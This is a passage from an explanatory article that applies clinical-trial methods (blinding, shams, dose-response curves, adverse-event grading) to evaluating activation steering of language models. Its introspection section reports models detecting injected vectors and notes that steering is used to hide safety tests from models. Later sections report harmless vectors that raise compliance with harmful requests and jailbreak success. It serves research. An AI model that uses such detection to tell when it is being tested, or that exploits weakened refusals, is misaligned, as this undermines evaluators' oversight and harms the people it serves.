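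The note may have helped judges understand an unclear prompt, so this doesn't show that the labels given with it were wrong. The note was also the same whichever model had answered. But if describing the prompt can change that many labels, describing the treatment could too, and that would affect only one arm.

Human raters aren't always a better standard than judge models. Jalal-Kamali cites earlier work in which human annotators agreed with each other only moderately, and uses the majority vote of five judge models. Luo and colleagues' raters all agreed on whether each reply was true, but their task was easier because each prompt concerned a fact with a known answer. This is a good reason to choose such facts for the primary endpoint.

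### Blinding the scorer

Blinding is easy when the replies are text files. Suppose the researcher has replies from the plain model, the real vector, a sham and a corrective prompt. A script can give each reply a random code and store the key where the scorers can't open it. Each scorer, human or model, then gets the user's message, the reply, the correct fact and the marking rules. The instructions shouldn't mention steering, and the researcher has to remove the corrective prompt from the transcript, because scorers could use it to tell which arm the reply came from.

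The script should also shuffle the replies from all the arms together, since scorers may become stricter or more lenient as they go. A judge model should score each reply in a fresh conversation, so that earlier replies can't influence it. If it compares replies in pairs, it should judge each pair in both orders, because judge models can favour a reply for its position.

Reply length is harder to hide from a scorer. If the vector makes replies longer, a scorer can use length to guess the arm, and judge models are known to favour long answers. Luo and colleagues limited replies to 64 tokens, which kept the arms' average lengths within 1.32 tokens of each other but cut nearly every reply short. Another option is to keep only pairs of replies of similar length, but that discards the cases the vector changed most. Asking for a two-sentence answer in every arm avoids both problems if the models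 comply. The researcher can then score a second set of replies at full length to check whether the result holds.

A final check is to ask scorers to guess which arm each reply came from. If half of 100 replies come from the vector arm, a person guessing at random gets 60 or more right only about 3 per cent of the time. Scorers may guess well because they notice more corrections, so a high number of right guesses doesn't prove that the blinding failed. Comparing guesses only among replies that received the same mark reduces this problem.

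### Do models notice the vector?

In a double-blind trial, patients don't know which treatment they received. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, so researchers often assume that the model can't tell it is being steered. To test this, they ask the model whether something has altered its activations, and count it as noticing if it says yes more often with a steering vector than without one. Noticing in this sense means that the model's answers carry information about the steering, and doesn't imply that the model experiences anything.

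The best-known tests, run at Anthropic, are reported in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, added a vector for a word such as "dust", and asked whether they detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It reported the injection before writing the word, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own text. In 100 runs without a vector, it never claimed to detect an injected thought.

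The question itself helped the model notice the injected concept. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without mentioning injection, 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept. A user's ordinary question about the Great Wall gives even less of a hint.

A vector might also push a model towards saying yes to anything. Lindsey found no such effect on unrelated yes-or-no questions. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided the problem by injecting a vector at one of ten positions in the prompt and asking the model which one, a question that a general tendency to say yes doesn't help answer. Three open-weight models of 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right position 44 to 66 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. These figures are favourable because Zou and colleagues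 kept the concepts that each model had located best in earlier runs.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, got the opposite result from Zou and colleagues with eight open-weight models of up to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered activations, attention heads or sparse-autoencoder features while the models answered ordinary benchmark questions. The models' reports distinguished altered runs from untouched ones with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained to make such reports scored close to 1, so the test could have detected this ability. Ferrara didn't select the concepts that are easiest for models to report, which may explain part of the disagreement.

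A model's "no" is weak evidence that the vector had no detectable effect on it. In Ferrara's tests, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but it stated lower confidence when Ferrara had intervened. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing the direction linked to refusals from Gemma-3-27B raised its detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Training to refuse may have taught the model to deny having internal states.

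### What this means for shams

Noticing the intervention would bias a comparison only if it happened more in one arm than in the other, and it often does when random vectors are the shams. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images, reported 61 per cent of concept vectors and 9 per cent of random vectors of the same relative strength. It named the concept only 3.3 per cent of the time, so it could detect a change without being able to identify it. Lindsey had to make random vectors four times as strong as the usual concept vectors before Opus 4.1 noticed any, and then it noticed only 9 in 100.

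A random vector is like a placebo pill that tastes different from the drug. A vector from an unrelated contrast is probably a closer match because it has a coherent meaning.

It's less clear how much noticing a vector changes a model's behaviour. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect steering vectors, and the best detected 95.5 per cent with no false alarms. Learning to detect the vectors didn't help the models resist them. Vectors meant to produce a wrong answer succeeded 14.1 per cent of the time on the original Gemma 2 9B and 39.6 per cent of the time after the training. But the training seriously damaged that model's general ability, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a healthy model would behave if it noticed a vector unprompted.

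Models sometimes resist steering without special training. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes steering five models off topic. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, sometimes broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. It may have been reacting to its own strange text as much as to the steering vector. Either way, the recovery makes the vector look weaker than it is, and a scorer who reads that phrase can guess which trial arm the response came from.

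The risk is greatest in safety tests that use vectors to hide from the model that it is being tested, as in Anthropic's experiments on Claude Opus 4.6. A model that detects the vector has a new reason to suspect a test. Because nothing carries over between runs, researchers can measure detection separately. They can apply the real vector and each sham at the strengths used in the experiment, ask the model whether a vector was injected, and publish the detection rate for every arm.

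## How does the effect change with strength?

As an internal intervention gets stronger, the target behaviour usually changes slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and at some point the text becomes incoherent. The strengths at which these changes happen differ between models, vectors and settings. Testing at only one strength can therefore make a good vector look useless or a destructive one look effective.

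### Why drug trials test several doses

The FDA's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), an ICH guideline, explains that a trial of one dose against placebo can show whether a drug works but not how its effect depends on dose. Showing that takes at least two doses plus placebo, and usually more doses. Companies too often learn at the end of a trial that the doses they tested were all too high or all too low.

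Doctors once prescribed diuretics for high blood pressure at doses so high that the extra drug disrupted patients' potassium levels without lowering their blood pressure further. The first studies of the HIV drug AZT used a high dose, and later studies found that lower doses worked as well and were much easier to tolerate. FDA defends approving AZT early because patients had no other treatment, but discourages doing so in less urgent cases.

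Cancer researchers traditionally raised the dose in small groups of patients until too many had severe side effects, then used the highest tolerable dose in later trials. That suited older chemotherapy, where a higher dose had a much larger effect. Many newer drugs act on a specific molecular pathway, and a lower dose may work about as well. Through *Project Optimus*, FDA is trying to change how companies choose these doses. Its guidance, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), recommends randomly assigning patients to several doses and comparing the results.

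*Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents* describes a trial that compared 960 mg a day of the lung cancer drug sotorasib with 240 mg in 209 patients. Tumours responded in 32.7 per cent of patients on the high dose and 24.8 per cent on the low one, and survival was similar, at 13 and 11.7 months. Severe side effects affected 35.6 per cent of patients on the high dose and 19.3 per cent on the low one. Regulators kept the higher dose, but someone who weighs side effects more heavily could reasonably prefer the lower one.

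Steering researchers sometimes choose a strength much as cancer researchers chose doses. When Anthropic suppressed Claude's representation of being tested, it used roughly the largest strength that didn't produce noticeably odd text. A strength that high can be a poor choice. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), stronger steering of Llama-3.1-8B raised the steering scores only slightly but severely reduced the model's performance on other tasks.

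### Potency, efficacy and the usable range

Pharmacologists often describe the effect of a drug with a four-parameter logistic curve:

E(α) = E₀ + (E_max − E₀) / (1 + (EC50/α)ⁿ)

Here α is the dose, E₀ is the outcome without the drug, and E_max is the level at which the outcome flattens out. EC50 is the dose that produces half the maximum effect, and n sets how steeply the curve rises. A drug with a low EC50 is potent, and a drug with a high maximum effect has high efficacy. The therapeutic window is the range of doses that help without doing unacceptable harm.

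Suppose the model corrects 20 per cent of false claims without the vector, and that corrections level off at 90 per cent, with an EC50 of 4 and n = 2. Suppose also that all replies are coherent without the vector and half are coherent at strength 12:

corrections = 20 + 70 / (1 + (4/α)²)

coherent replies = 100 / (1 + (α/12)⁴)

If the researcher wants at least 60 per cent corrections, α must be at least 4.6. If at least 90 per cent of replies must be coherent, α can't exceed 6.9. The usable range is therefore 4.6 to 6.9.

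A researcher who tests only strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 could miss a strength that works. Strength 4 produces too few corrections (55 per cent) and strength 8 too few coherent replies (84 per cent), so all five strengths fail. Curves fitted to these results would suggest that a strength between 4 and 8 may work. A new run at 5.5 should give about 66 per cent corrections and 96 per cent coherent replies.

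One vector can also have higher potency than another but lower efficacy. For example, a hypothetical second vector might have an EC50 of 1 and level off at 50 per cent corrections. At strength 2, it would produce 44 per cent corrections, compared with 34 per cent for the first vector. At strength 8, it would produce about 50 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the first. A paper that tested only strength 2 would recommend the second vector, which is the wrong choice for anyone who needs 60 per cent corrections because it never exceeds 50.

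### From chat to agents

Researchers usually set a vector's strength in ordinary chat, but people increasingly use models as agents, which call tools and work over many turns. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) measured whole dose-response curves in both settings for vectors that made models refuse requests either more often or less often. Pinto tested eight combinations of model and aim across six models, with 200 items per combination.

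The usual way to compare two settings is to divide one effect by the other at a chosen strength:

gain = effect as an agent / effect in chat

A gain above 1 suggests that the agent setting amplifies the vector, and a gain below 1 suggests that the setting weakens it. In all five combinations that Pinto could score this way, the gain was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. With the vector that made Qwen2.5-7B refuse more, the gain fell from 10.05 at the lowest strength to 0.84 at the highest. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.07 to 1.11. Testing only one strength could therefore have led to either conclusion for either model, depending on the strength chosen.

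A shift of the curve explains much of this. Suppose two curves level off at the same height, but one has its midpoint (its EC50) at 33.0, like Qwen's curve in chat, and the other at 20.6, like Qwen's curve as an agent. If n is 4 for both, the gain is 6.3 at strength 10, 4.0 at strength 20 and 1.1 at strength 60, where both curves have nearly levelled off. A shift alone can't bring the gain below 1, so the real curves must also differ in shape, unless noise accounts for the crossing. In Pinto's own test, three of the five pairs of curves differed by more than a shift.

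Similar gains can also hide opposite shifts. Llama at strength 9 had a gain of 1.00, and Qwen2.5-7B at strength 53 had a gain of 1.04. Yet Llama needed a higher strength as an agent than in chat, and Qwen needed a lower one. The fitted midpoints show this directly:

| Model and aim | Chat | Agent | Agent ÷ chat | Shift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusals | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 | +1.01 (0.78 to 1.27) |
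| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusals | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 | −12.4 (−13.7 to −10.9) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fewer refusals | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 | −10.9 (−15.8 to −4.6) |
| OLMo-2-7B, fewer refusals | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 | −5.5 (−7.9 to −3.2) |
| Gemma-3-12B, more refusals | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 | −886 (−945 to −806) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusals | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 | −0.2 (−1.3 to 0.8) |
| OLMo-2-7B, more refusals (excluded) | 16.7 | 37.1 | 2.22 | +20.4 (18.9 to 21.8) |
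| Starling-7B, fewer refusals (excluded) | 7.3 | 6.9 | 0.95 | −0.4 (−1.2 to 0.5) |

In chat, Qwen shows half the maximum effect at a strength of 33, which is 1.6 times the strength at this midpoint when it acts as an agent. Llama's midpoint strength in chat would be too weak for an agent.

The curves levelled off at heights that differed by at most 0.013 between settings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pinto doesn't conclude that potency changed and efficacy didn't, although the result looks that way. A vector that suppresses refusals has no further effect once no refusals remain, so two settings can end at the same floor even if one had more refusals to remove.

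### A midpoint made of gibberish

The largest upward shift in the table is an artefact. When OLMo-2-7B acted as an agent, its measured response to the refusal vector rose with strength, reaching 0.995 at strength 30. At strength 43 it fell to −0.005 because only 2 of 200 replies were still coherent.

Pinto's fitting program gave more weight to strengths where the results varied less. At one strength, only two replies were left, too few for the program to estimate the variation, so it used its minimum value and gave the least reliable point the greatest weight. The fitted curve then fell instead of rising, with its midpoint at 37.1, on the decline toward the collapse. The shift is −3.6 when measured by where the responses first crossed the halfway mark, but +20.4 when measured by the fitted curves.

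Pinto caught the error by applying a rule set earlier. For each combination, Pinto had found the strength beyond which the real vector separated the two settings no better than random vectors of the same length. Both midpoints had to lie below that limit, and OLMo's didn't. Excluding OLMo's result weakened Pinto's case that shifts go both ways, because it was the largest upward shift.

That leaves Llama as the only model with an upward shift, and the result is fragile. When Pinto dropped every strength above the limit before fitting, the shift was +1.35, but its interval, −0.03 to 1.59, included zero. Replication by another group would help, because Pinto is the sole author and an autonomous AI research loop ran the experiments. The evidence that a single gain is misleading is stronger, because even without Llama, the gain crossed 1 in all four of the other combinations.

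### Why curves level off or turn back

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what a difference-of-means vector does in a simplified model. Each concept in it is a separate set of tokens, and the model has learned its training data perfectly. Steering then changes the probability of each next token z as follows:

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(α M(z))

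M(z) is the average log-probability of z after prompts that show the target behaviour, minus the average after prompts that don't. Differentiating the log of this probability gives:

d log p_α(z) / dα = M(z) − (average M under the steered probabilities)

A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, which raises the average. As steering gets stronger, the average rises above the M of most tokens that gained at first, and they start to lose probability. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining.

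Suppose a reply can begin with "Yes", "Actually" or "No", with M equal to 0, 1 and 2:

| Strength | Yes | Actually | No | Actually or No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 1 | 45% | 33% | 22% | 55% |
| 2 | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| 3 | 3% | 16% | 81% | 97% |
| 5 | 0% | 3% | 97% | 100% |

"Actually" peaks at about 34 per cent and then declines, while the total for the two correcting words follows an S-shaped curve. A researcher who measured only "Actually" would think the vector stopped working at strength 2, but one who measured the total would see steady improvement up to strength 5, where the model opens almost every reply with "No".

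The theory also predicts that when the strength α is close to zero, the model's error in predicting ordinary text grows with the square of α, as does off-target KL. Halving the strength therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter. The effect on the target behaviour is roughly proportional to α in this range, so small doses do relatively little damage for the change they produce.

At very large strengths, a different mechanism determines the effect in real models. Transformers rescale the residual stream before using it, so only its direction affects the output. Once αv is much longer than the original activation, that direction is almost entirely the direction of v, so the prompt no longer affects the output and increasing α further changes nothing.

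Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven language models. The probability of individual tokens rose and fell as expected. The damage was lowest around zero strength and rose in both directions before levelling off. How often the concept appeared in sampled text mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but not when punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

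One suggested way to choose a strength has two steps. The researcher first finds the largest strength that doesn't cause clear degeneration, such as output that no longer depends on the prompt. The researcher then looks below that strength for the one that gives the most of the concept within a set limit on damage. The effect peaks at different strengths for different prompts, so no single strength will be best for all of them.

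### Tipping points

The average score can fall gradually as steering strength increases, even if each prompt has a sharp threshold. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that first attempts at an answer tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, so an average score of 30 out of 100 can come from a mixture of good and ruined answers. Raising the strength makes more of the answers fail, which gradually lowers the average.

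The FDA distinguishes the average dose-response curve for a population from the curves of individual patients, which are harder to measure. A researcher testing an intervention on a model can run each prompt at every strength tested and plot both the individual curves and the average.

Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested closely spaced strengths in *CBMAS* to look for tipping points. They used a vector to steer GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, towards reassuring answers, and measured the gap between its logits for two lettered options. When they added the vector at layer 3, the gap at layer 6 rose steadily with strength, and the option with the higher logit switched near strength zero. A random vector and one at right angles to the real vector had almost no effect.

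A flip so close to zero suggests that the model was nearly undecided to begin with, so it is weak evidence that the vector is powerful. Ismail and colleagues call the location coarse, and they measured only the next token. Their random control vector had length one, so it was a weaker dose if the steering vector was longer.

The effect on longer text can have more than one threshold. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a flip point, a best strength and a collapse point, and suggests starting at a strength of about 0.005. At 0.03 and above, Qwen2.5 models inserted Chinese words that matched the emotion, which a test at the starting strength would have missed.

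### Strengths in different models

The midpoints in Pinto's chat tests ranged from 4.84 to 2,320, so a strength of 40 would be far too much for one model and almost nothing for another. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) found that every method it tested began to damage the model at a scale of about 40, and suggested that the threshold might be universal. It may hold across those methods, but the number doesn't carry over to other models.

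Much of the variation comes from the length of the residual stream. A vector of length 5 is half as long as an activation of length 10 but only 0.5 per cent as long as one of length 1,000. The obvious remedy is to report a relative strength:

relative strength = α‖v‖ / (typical ‖h‖)

Pinto divided each chat midpoint by the typical length of that model's activations. Across the six valid combinations, this reduced the ratio of the largest midpoint to the smallest from 479 to 21.7. Without Gemma, the ratio after this division was only 2.7.

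In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) added the output vector of a single neuron to the residual stream, and Gemma was again the outlier. The text from Qwen and Llama models collapsed when the added vector was 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as the activation, while Gemma's collapsed at 0.31 times. Liu links this to Gemma's activations, which lie mostly along one direction. An added vector as long as the activation would therefore be within the coherent range for a Llama model but more than three times the collapse point for Gemma.

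Relative strength doesn't explain the shift from chat to agents either. Activations were 9 to 14 per cent shorter in the agent setting, so the same vector was a slightly larger relative push. That would lower every midpoint a little, but Llama's midpoints rose and Qwen2.5-7B's fell by 37 and 64 per cent. Rescaling gives a sensible starting point in a new model or setting, but the researcher still has to search from there. Matching off-target KL, as Luo and colleagues did with their shams, is more direct because KL measures the disturbance itself.

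### Is the usable range narrower in larger models?

Steering may stop working as models grow if large models become incoherent before they change their behaviour. An informal LessWrong post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, reports this pattern in Gemma 3 models of several sizes. The models were asked what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) and steered towards answering "owl" by adding the difference between "owl" and "hawk". They also attempted five simple Python problems at each strength. Larger models had a narrower range of strengths at which they gave the wrong answer but could still code, and the largest became incoherent before they said "owl". Two more questions, tried on the three smaller models, gave the same pattern.

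The test was small, with three factual questions and five coding problems. The post's author suspects that well-known facts are especially hard to override, perhaps because larger models store them in more places. All the models were from the Gemma family, which collapsed unusually early in Liu's experiments, so the result may not extend to other model families.

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest effect of steering on multiple-choice questions about refusal was smaller in larger models. The paper's fitted formula gives an effect of about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion one and 0.08 for the 70-billion one. The formula has three adjustable numbers and the study has three model sizes, so the good fit is no evidence of a scaling law. The researchers varied the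 layer but not the strength, so the larger models may have needed a higher dose to show the same effect. In that case, steering would be less potent in larger models but would not have lower efficacy.

Results from the Pythia family of models suggest the opposite. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, and the average effect of steering grew about 3.4 times. Both levelled off above 2.8 billion parameters. The count is based on a measure that predicts steering success, while the average effect was measured by steering the models.

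The three studies measured different things, and only the Gemma post measured a usable range. The question remains open. Answering it would take full sweeps of strength on several sizes of at least two model families, with the same behaviours and the same limit on incoherence.

### What a sweep should report

In both settings, Pinto required at least five strengths, with the highest at least four times the lowest and the midpoint between them. Only one of the 25 two-setting sweeps in an earlier study met this rule. Five is a reasonable minimum for fitting a curve with four parameters, though it leaves little data for checking the fit. The sweep also needs a run at zero strength and a few extra strengths wherever the behaviour or the coherence changes fastest. A researcher who wants to use the vector in an agent should repeat the sweep in that agent.

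At each strength, the report should give the share of replies that were coherent and the number analysed. Even among Pinto's valid combinations, one strength had only eight pairs of replies left after the incoherent ones were removed. But a coherence check can't replace a test of ability. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), the least coherent replies from steered Llama models were right 30 to 35 per cent of the time, and the most coherent 70 to 90 per cent. Coherence and accuracy correlated at only about 0.3 in both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, so many fluent replies were wrong.

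Shams should also be tested at every strength, because a random vector that does nothing at a low strength can change behaviour at a high one, as the story-writing experiment showed. Plotting the shams beside the real vector shows where the real vector's advantage begins and where it disappears. Blinding should hide the strength as well as the arm, because people may expect a higher dose to work better, as the FDA warns.

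## What else does the intervention change?

Steering one behaviour usually changes many others. In a study of 67 behaviours, a typical steering vector measurably shifted between a third and a half of the other behaviours. Other researchers found that vectors built for harmless purposes, such as tidier formatting, can make models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Researchers often check for side effects with a single general-knowledge benchmark, which can miss all of these changes.

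### How trials record harms

Investigators in a drug trial look for harms in two ways. They ask every patient about a list of expected problems, such as nausea and headaches, and they ask an open question, such as "How have you been since your last visit?", which can reveal problems nobody thought to list. If a suspected reaction is serious and isn't already in the drug's safety information, the company has 15 days under ICH rules to tell regulators, or 7 days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening.

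Investigators also grade the severity of each event, so that a few heart attacks aren't lost among many mild rashes. Cancer trials use five grades. The last column gives one possible equivalent of each grade for an AI model.

| Grade | In a patient | In a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild, needs no treatment | Replies get slightly longer or stiffer |
| 2 | Moderate, limits some daily activities | The model refuses some harmless requests |
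| 3 | Severe, may need hospital care | The model contradicts a user who has a medicine's dose right |
| 4 | Life-threatening | The model gives usable help with a dangerous request |
| 5 | Death | Someone dies after acting on a reply |

A trial also has stopping rules. At set times, an independent committee reviews the results knowing which group got the drug, and can end the trial early if patients on the drug are doing worse, as happened with encainide and flecainide. Committees usually require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

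After approval, the drug reaches people whom the trials left out, such as patients who are older, sicker or on several other medicines. Doctors and patients report suspected reactions, but nobody knows how many people took the drug without trouble, so regulators can't calculate a rate from the reports alone. They compare shares of reports instead. If liver failure makes up 4 per cent of reports about one drug and 1 per cent of reports about all others, the ratio of 4 is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the drug caused the liver failure.

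### What one benchmark misses

Researchers often check whether a vector has damaged a model by running only MMLU or a similar test. This can miss other kinds of damage, just as a drug trial that measured only blood pressure could miss other side effects.

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used five methods to steer three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests more often, hallucinate less or show less bias. They then measured the effects on 17 datasets in seven areas: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. Social behaviour here includes flattering the user, favouring certain brands and prolonging a conversation for no reason.

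They summarise the unintended changes in one number:

entanglement = √[ (1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)² ]

The sum covers the n datasets outside the steered area. On average, entanglement stayed below 2 per cent for reasoning. For social behaviour and moral and political judgement, it was around 5 per cent in two models and above 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76 per cent. Testing these vectors on a reasoning benchmark alone would have shown almost no side effects. Similarly, most of the damage that Anand found after sequential editing did not show up in MMLU scores.

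The entanglement score can also hide harms. If one of 16 datasets falls by 20 points and the others stay the same, entanglement is only 5. Squaring the changes also discards their direction, which can differ between models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Researchers therefore need to publish each score as well as the average.

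### Sixty-seven behaviours at once

The seventeen datasets still cover only problems that researchers expected. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) came closer to asking the open question that clinical investigators put to patients. They measured how steering each of 67 behaviours, from showing empathy to adding security checks to code, changed all the others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

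The researchers built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, and kept it only if it reliably changed that behaviour. Some behaviours can't appear in some conversations (a model can't de-escalate with a calm user), so they used six sets of 16 prompts, ranging from vague requests to borderline-harmful ones. For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent and picked five evenly spaced strengths within it. They then generated four replies per prompt at each strength, or about 128,000 replies per model. A judge model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly always from 1 to 4.

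For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores:

b = Σ (α − ᾱ) s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

Here α is the strength, ᾱ the average strength, s the score of one reply, and b the change in score per unit of strength. Suppose we apply the vector against false claims at strengths −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the scores for showing initiative average 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5. The slope is 1.3/10, or 0.13. Over the range of 4 units, the initiative score rises by 0.13 × 4 = 0.52 points. Ong and colleagues averaged the slopes over all 96 prompts and multiplied the result by the width of the range to get the size of each side effect.

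Some of these averages will differ from zero by luck. With M as the average slope and σ as the standard deviation of the slopes across prompts, the test statistic is:

t = M / (σ/√96)

On Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues tested 3,432 pairs, each with one steered and one measured behaviour. If steering had no side effects, a 5 per cent threshold would still flag about 172 of them. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of false alarms among the flagged pairs. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/3,432. Every pair up to that rank counts as significant. Here k was 1,124, which puts the cut-off at about 0.016. We should expect no more than about 56 of the 1,124 to be false alarms.

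| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours with a working vector | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of those effects, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of them above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

These effects appeared at steering strengths where the text was still coherent, so a coherence check wouldn't have caught them. Each effect size measures the change from the strongest negative steering to the strongest positive, so a developer who steers in only one direction would see about half as much change, or 0.10 to 0.13 points for the median effect.

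Random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. However, this check covered only six cells with a single random seed, which is weak evidence for a matrix of thousands. Splitting the prompts in half gives better evidence that the effects are real. Among the 100 largest effects in each half, at least 99 per cent had the same sign in the other half.

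It's less certain that the judge's scores measure the behaviours they're named after. A second judge model from another family agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement passed the preset threshold of 0.70 on only four, including empathy and the detection of harmful intent.

Many of the side effects seem to have a common source, since a single pattern accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in the matrix. The pattern ranges from terse, minimal answers to answers with more unrequested suggestions, examples and background. Differences in reply length explain at most 19 per cent of the side effects, so the judge wasn't simply scoring longer text higher. A vector against false claims could easily trigger this pattern, because corrections tend to come with explanations.

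### Why similar vectors can have opposite side effects

Measuring every effect of an intervention takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. The obvious one is to compare vectors. If the vector for correcting users points in nearly the same direction as the vector for rudeness, we might expect corrections to be ruder.

Two behaviours can have side effects on each other with opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs. Cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, so it predicts the same sign for both effects and must be wrong about one of them for these pairs.

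A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let the vector for behaviour A be (1, 0) and the vector for B be (0.6, 0.8), which gives them a cosine of 0.6. The model expresses each behaviour according to a readout, a direction that need not match the steering vector. Let the readout for A be (1, −1) and the readout for B be (1, 0.5). The effect of steering one behaviour on the other is the dot product of the first one's vector and the second one's readout:

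effect of A on B = (1, 0)·(1, 0.5) = 1

effect of B on A = (0.6, 0.8)·(1, −1) = −0.2

Both vectors still increase their own behaviour, by 1 each. Steering A also increases B, but steering B reduces A.

Asymmetry only partly explains why cosine similarity predicts these effects poorly. We can split the matrix of effects into a part that stays the same when the two behaviours swap places and a part that changes sign. The part that changes sign makes up 35 to 41 per cent of the matrix's total squared size, so a perfect symmetric score could still account for roughly 60 per cent. The best version of cosine similarity explained at most 23 per cent, and which version was best varied by model.

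### Can researchers forecast side effects?

Ong and colleagues' own forecast follows the logic of the example. From 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary, unsteered replies per model, they learned a readout r for each behaviour and a matrix W that predicts how activations change between the steered layer and a later one. The forecast for steering behaviour i and measuring behaviour j is:

predicted effect = (W vᵢ)·rⱼ

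Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the new method got the sign right in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. All these predictions were for behaviours it hadn't seen in the matrix. But plain cosine similarity scored 66 to 75 per cent on its own top tenth, and chance could explain the difference between the two methods. The new method has clearer advantages in ranking side effects and in covering behaviours for which no working vector exists.

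The size of a side effect depends mostly on which behaviour is affected, since some behaviours shift under almost any vector. Each behaviour's general sensitivity was a better guide to the largest effects than the forecast was. Even when Ong and colleagues used the forecast to flag half of all pairs, the flagged pairs included only 62 to 69 per cent of the largest effects. Such a forecast can help developers decide what to test first, but testing only what it flagged would miss about a third of the largest effects.

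### When harmless vectors weaken refusals

The most serious side effect in the literature is a loss of safety. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied vectors that a well-meaning developer might use. One was meant to stop models refusing harmless requests. On Llama-3-8B, it cut those refusals from 2 per cent to zero but raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 2 to 38.5 per cent. Another was meant to make models write in JSON, a standard data format. On Llama-2-7B, it raised the share of valid JSON from 61 to 74 per cent, but also raised the share of harmful answers from 0 to 11.5 per cent. Both vectors would pass a test that measured only their intended benefit.

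Steering can also make a model easier or harder to jailbreak. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the vector, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. But a vector that made the models harder to jailbreak also made them refuse more harmless requests. A safety test that contains only harmful requests can therefore give a high score to a model that refuses every request.

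Even random vectors can do this kind of harm. The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) reported that steering in a random direction raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to between 2 and 27 per cent. The abstract of the version at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives a range of 1 to 13 per cent, so the first numbers may have been too high.

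The 67-behaviour study measured a different outcome, which may explain why random vectors had only tiny effects there. An average score over borderline prompts can barely change even when a few refusals of plainly harmful requests become answers. The small size of Ong and colleagues' random control could also explain some of the difference.

In a test of harm, unlike a test of benefit, the most important comparison is with the unmodified model. A sham only helps to explain where the harm comes from. If a random vector causes as many harmful answers as the real one, people using the model with the real vector still get those answers.

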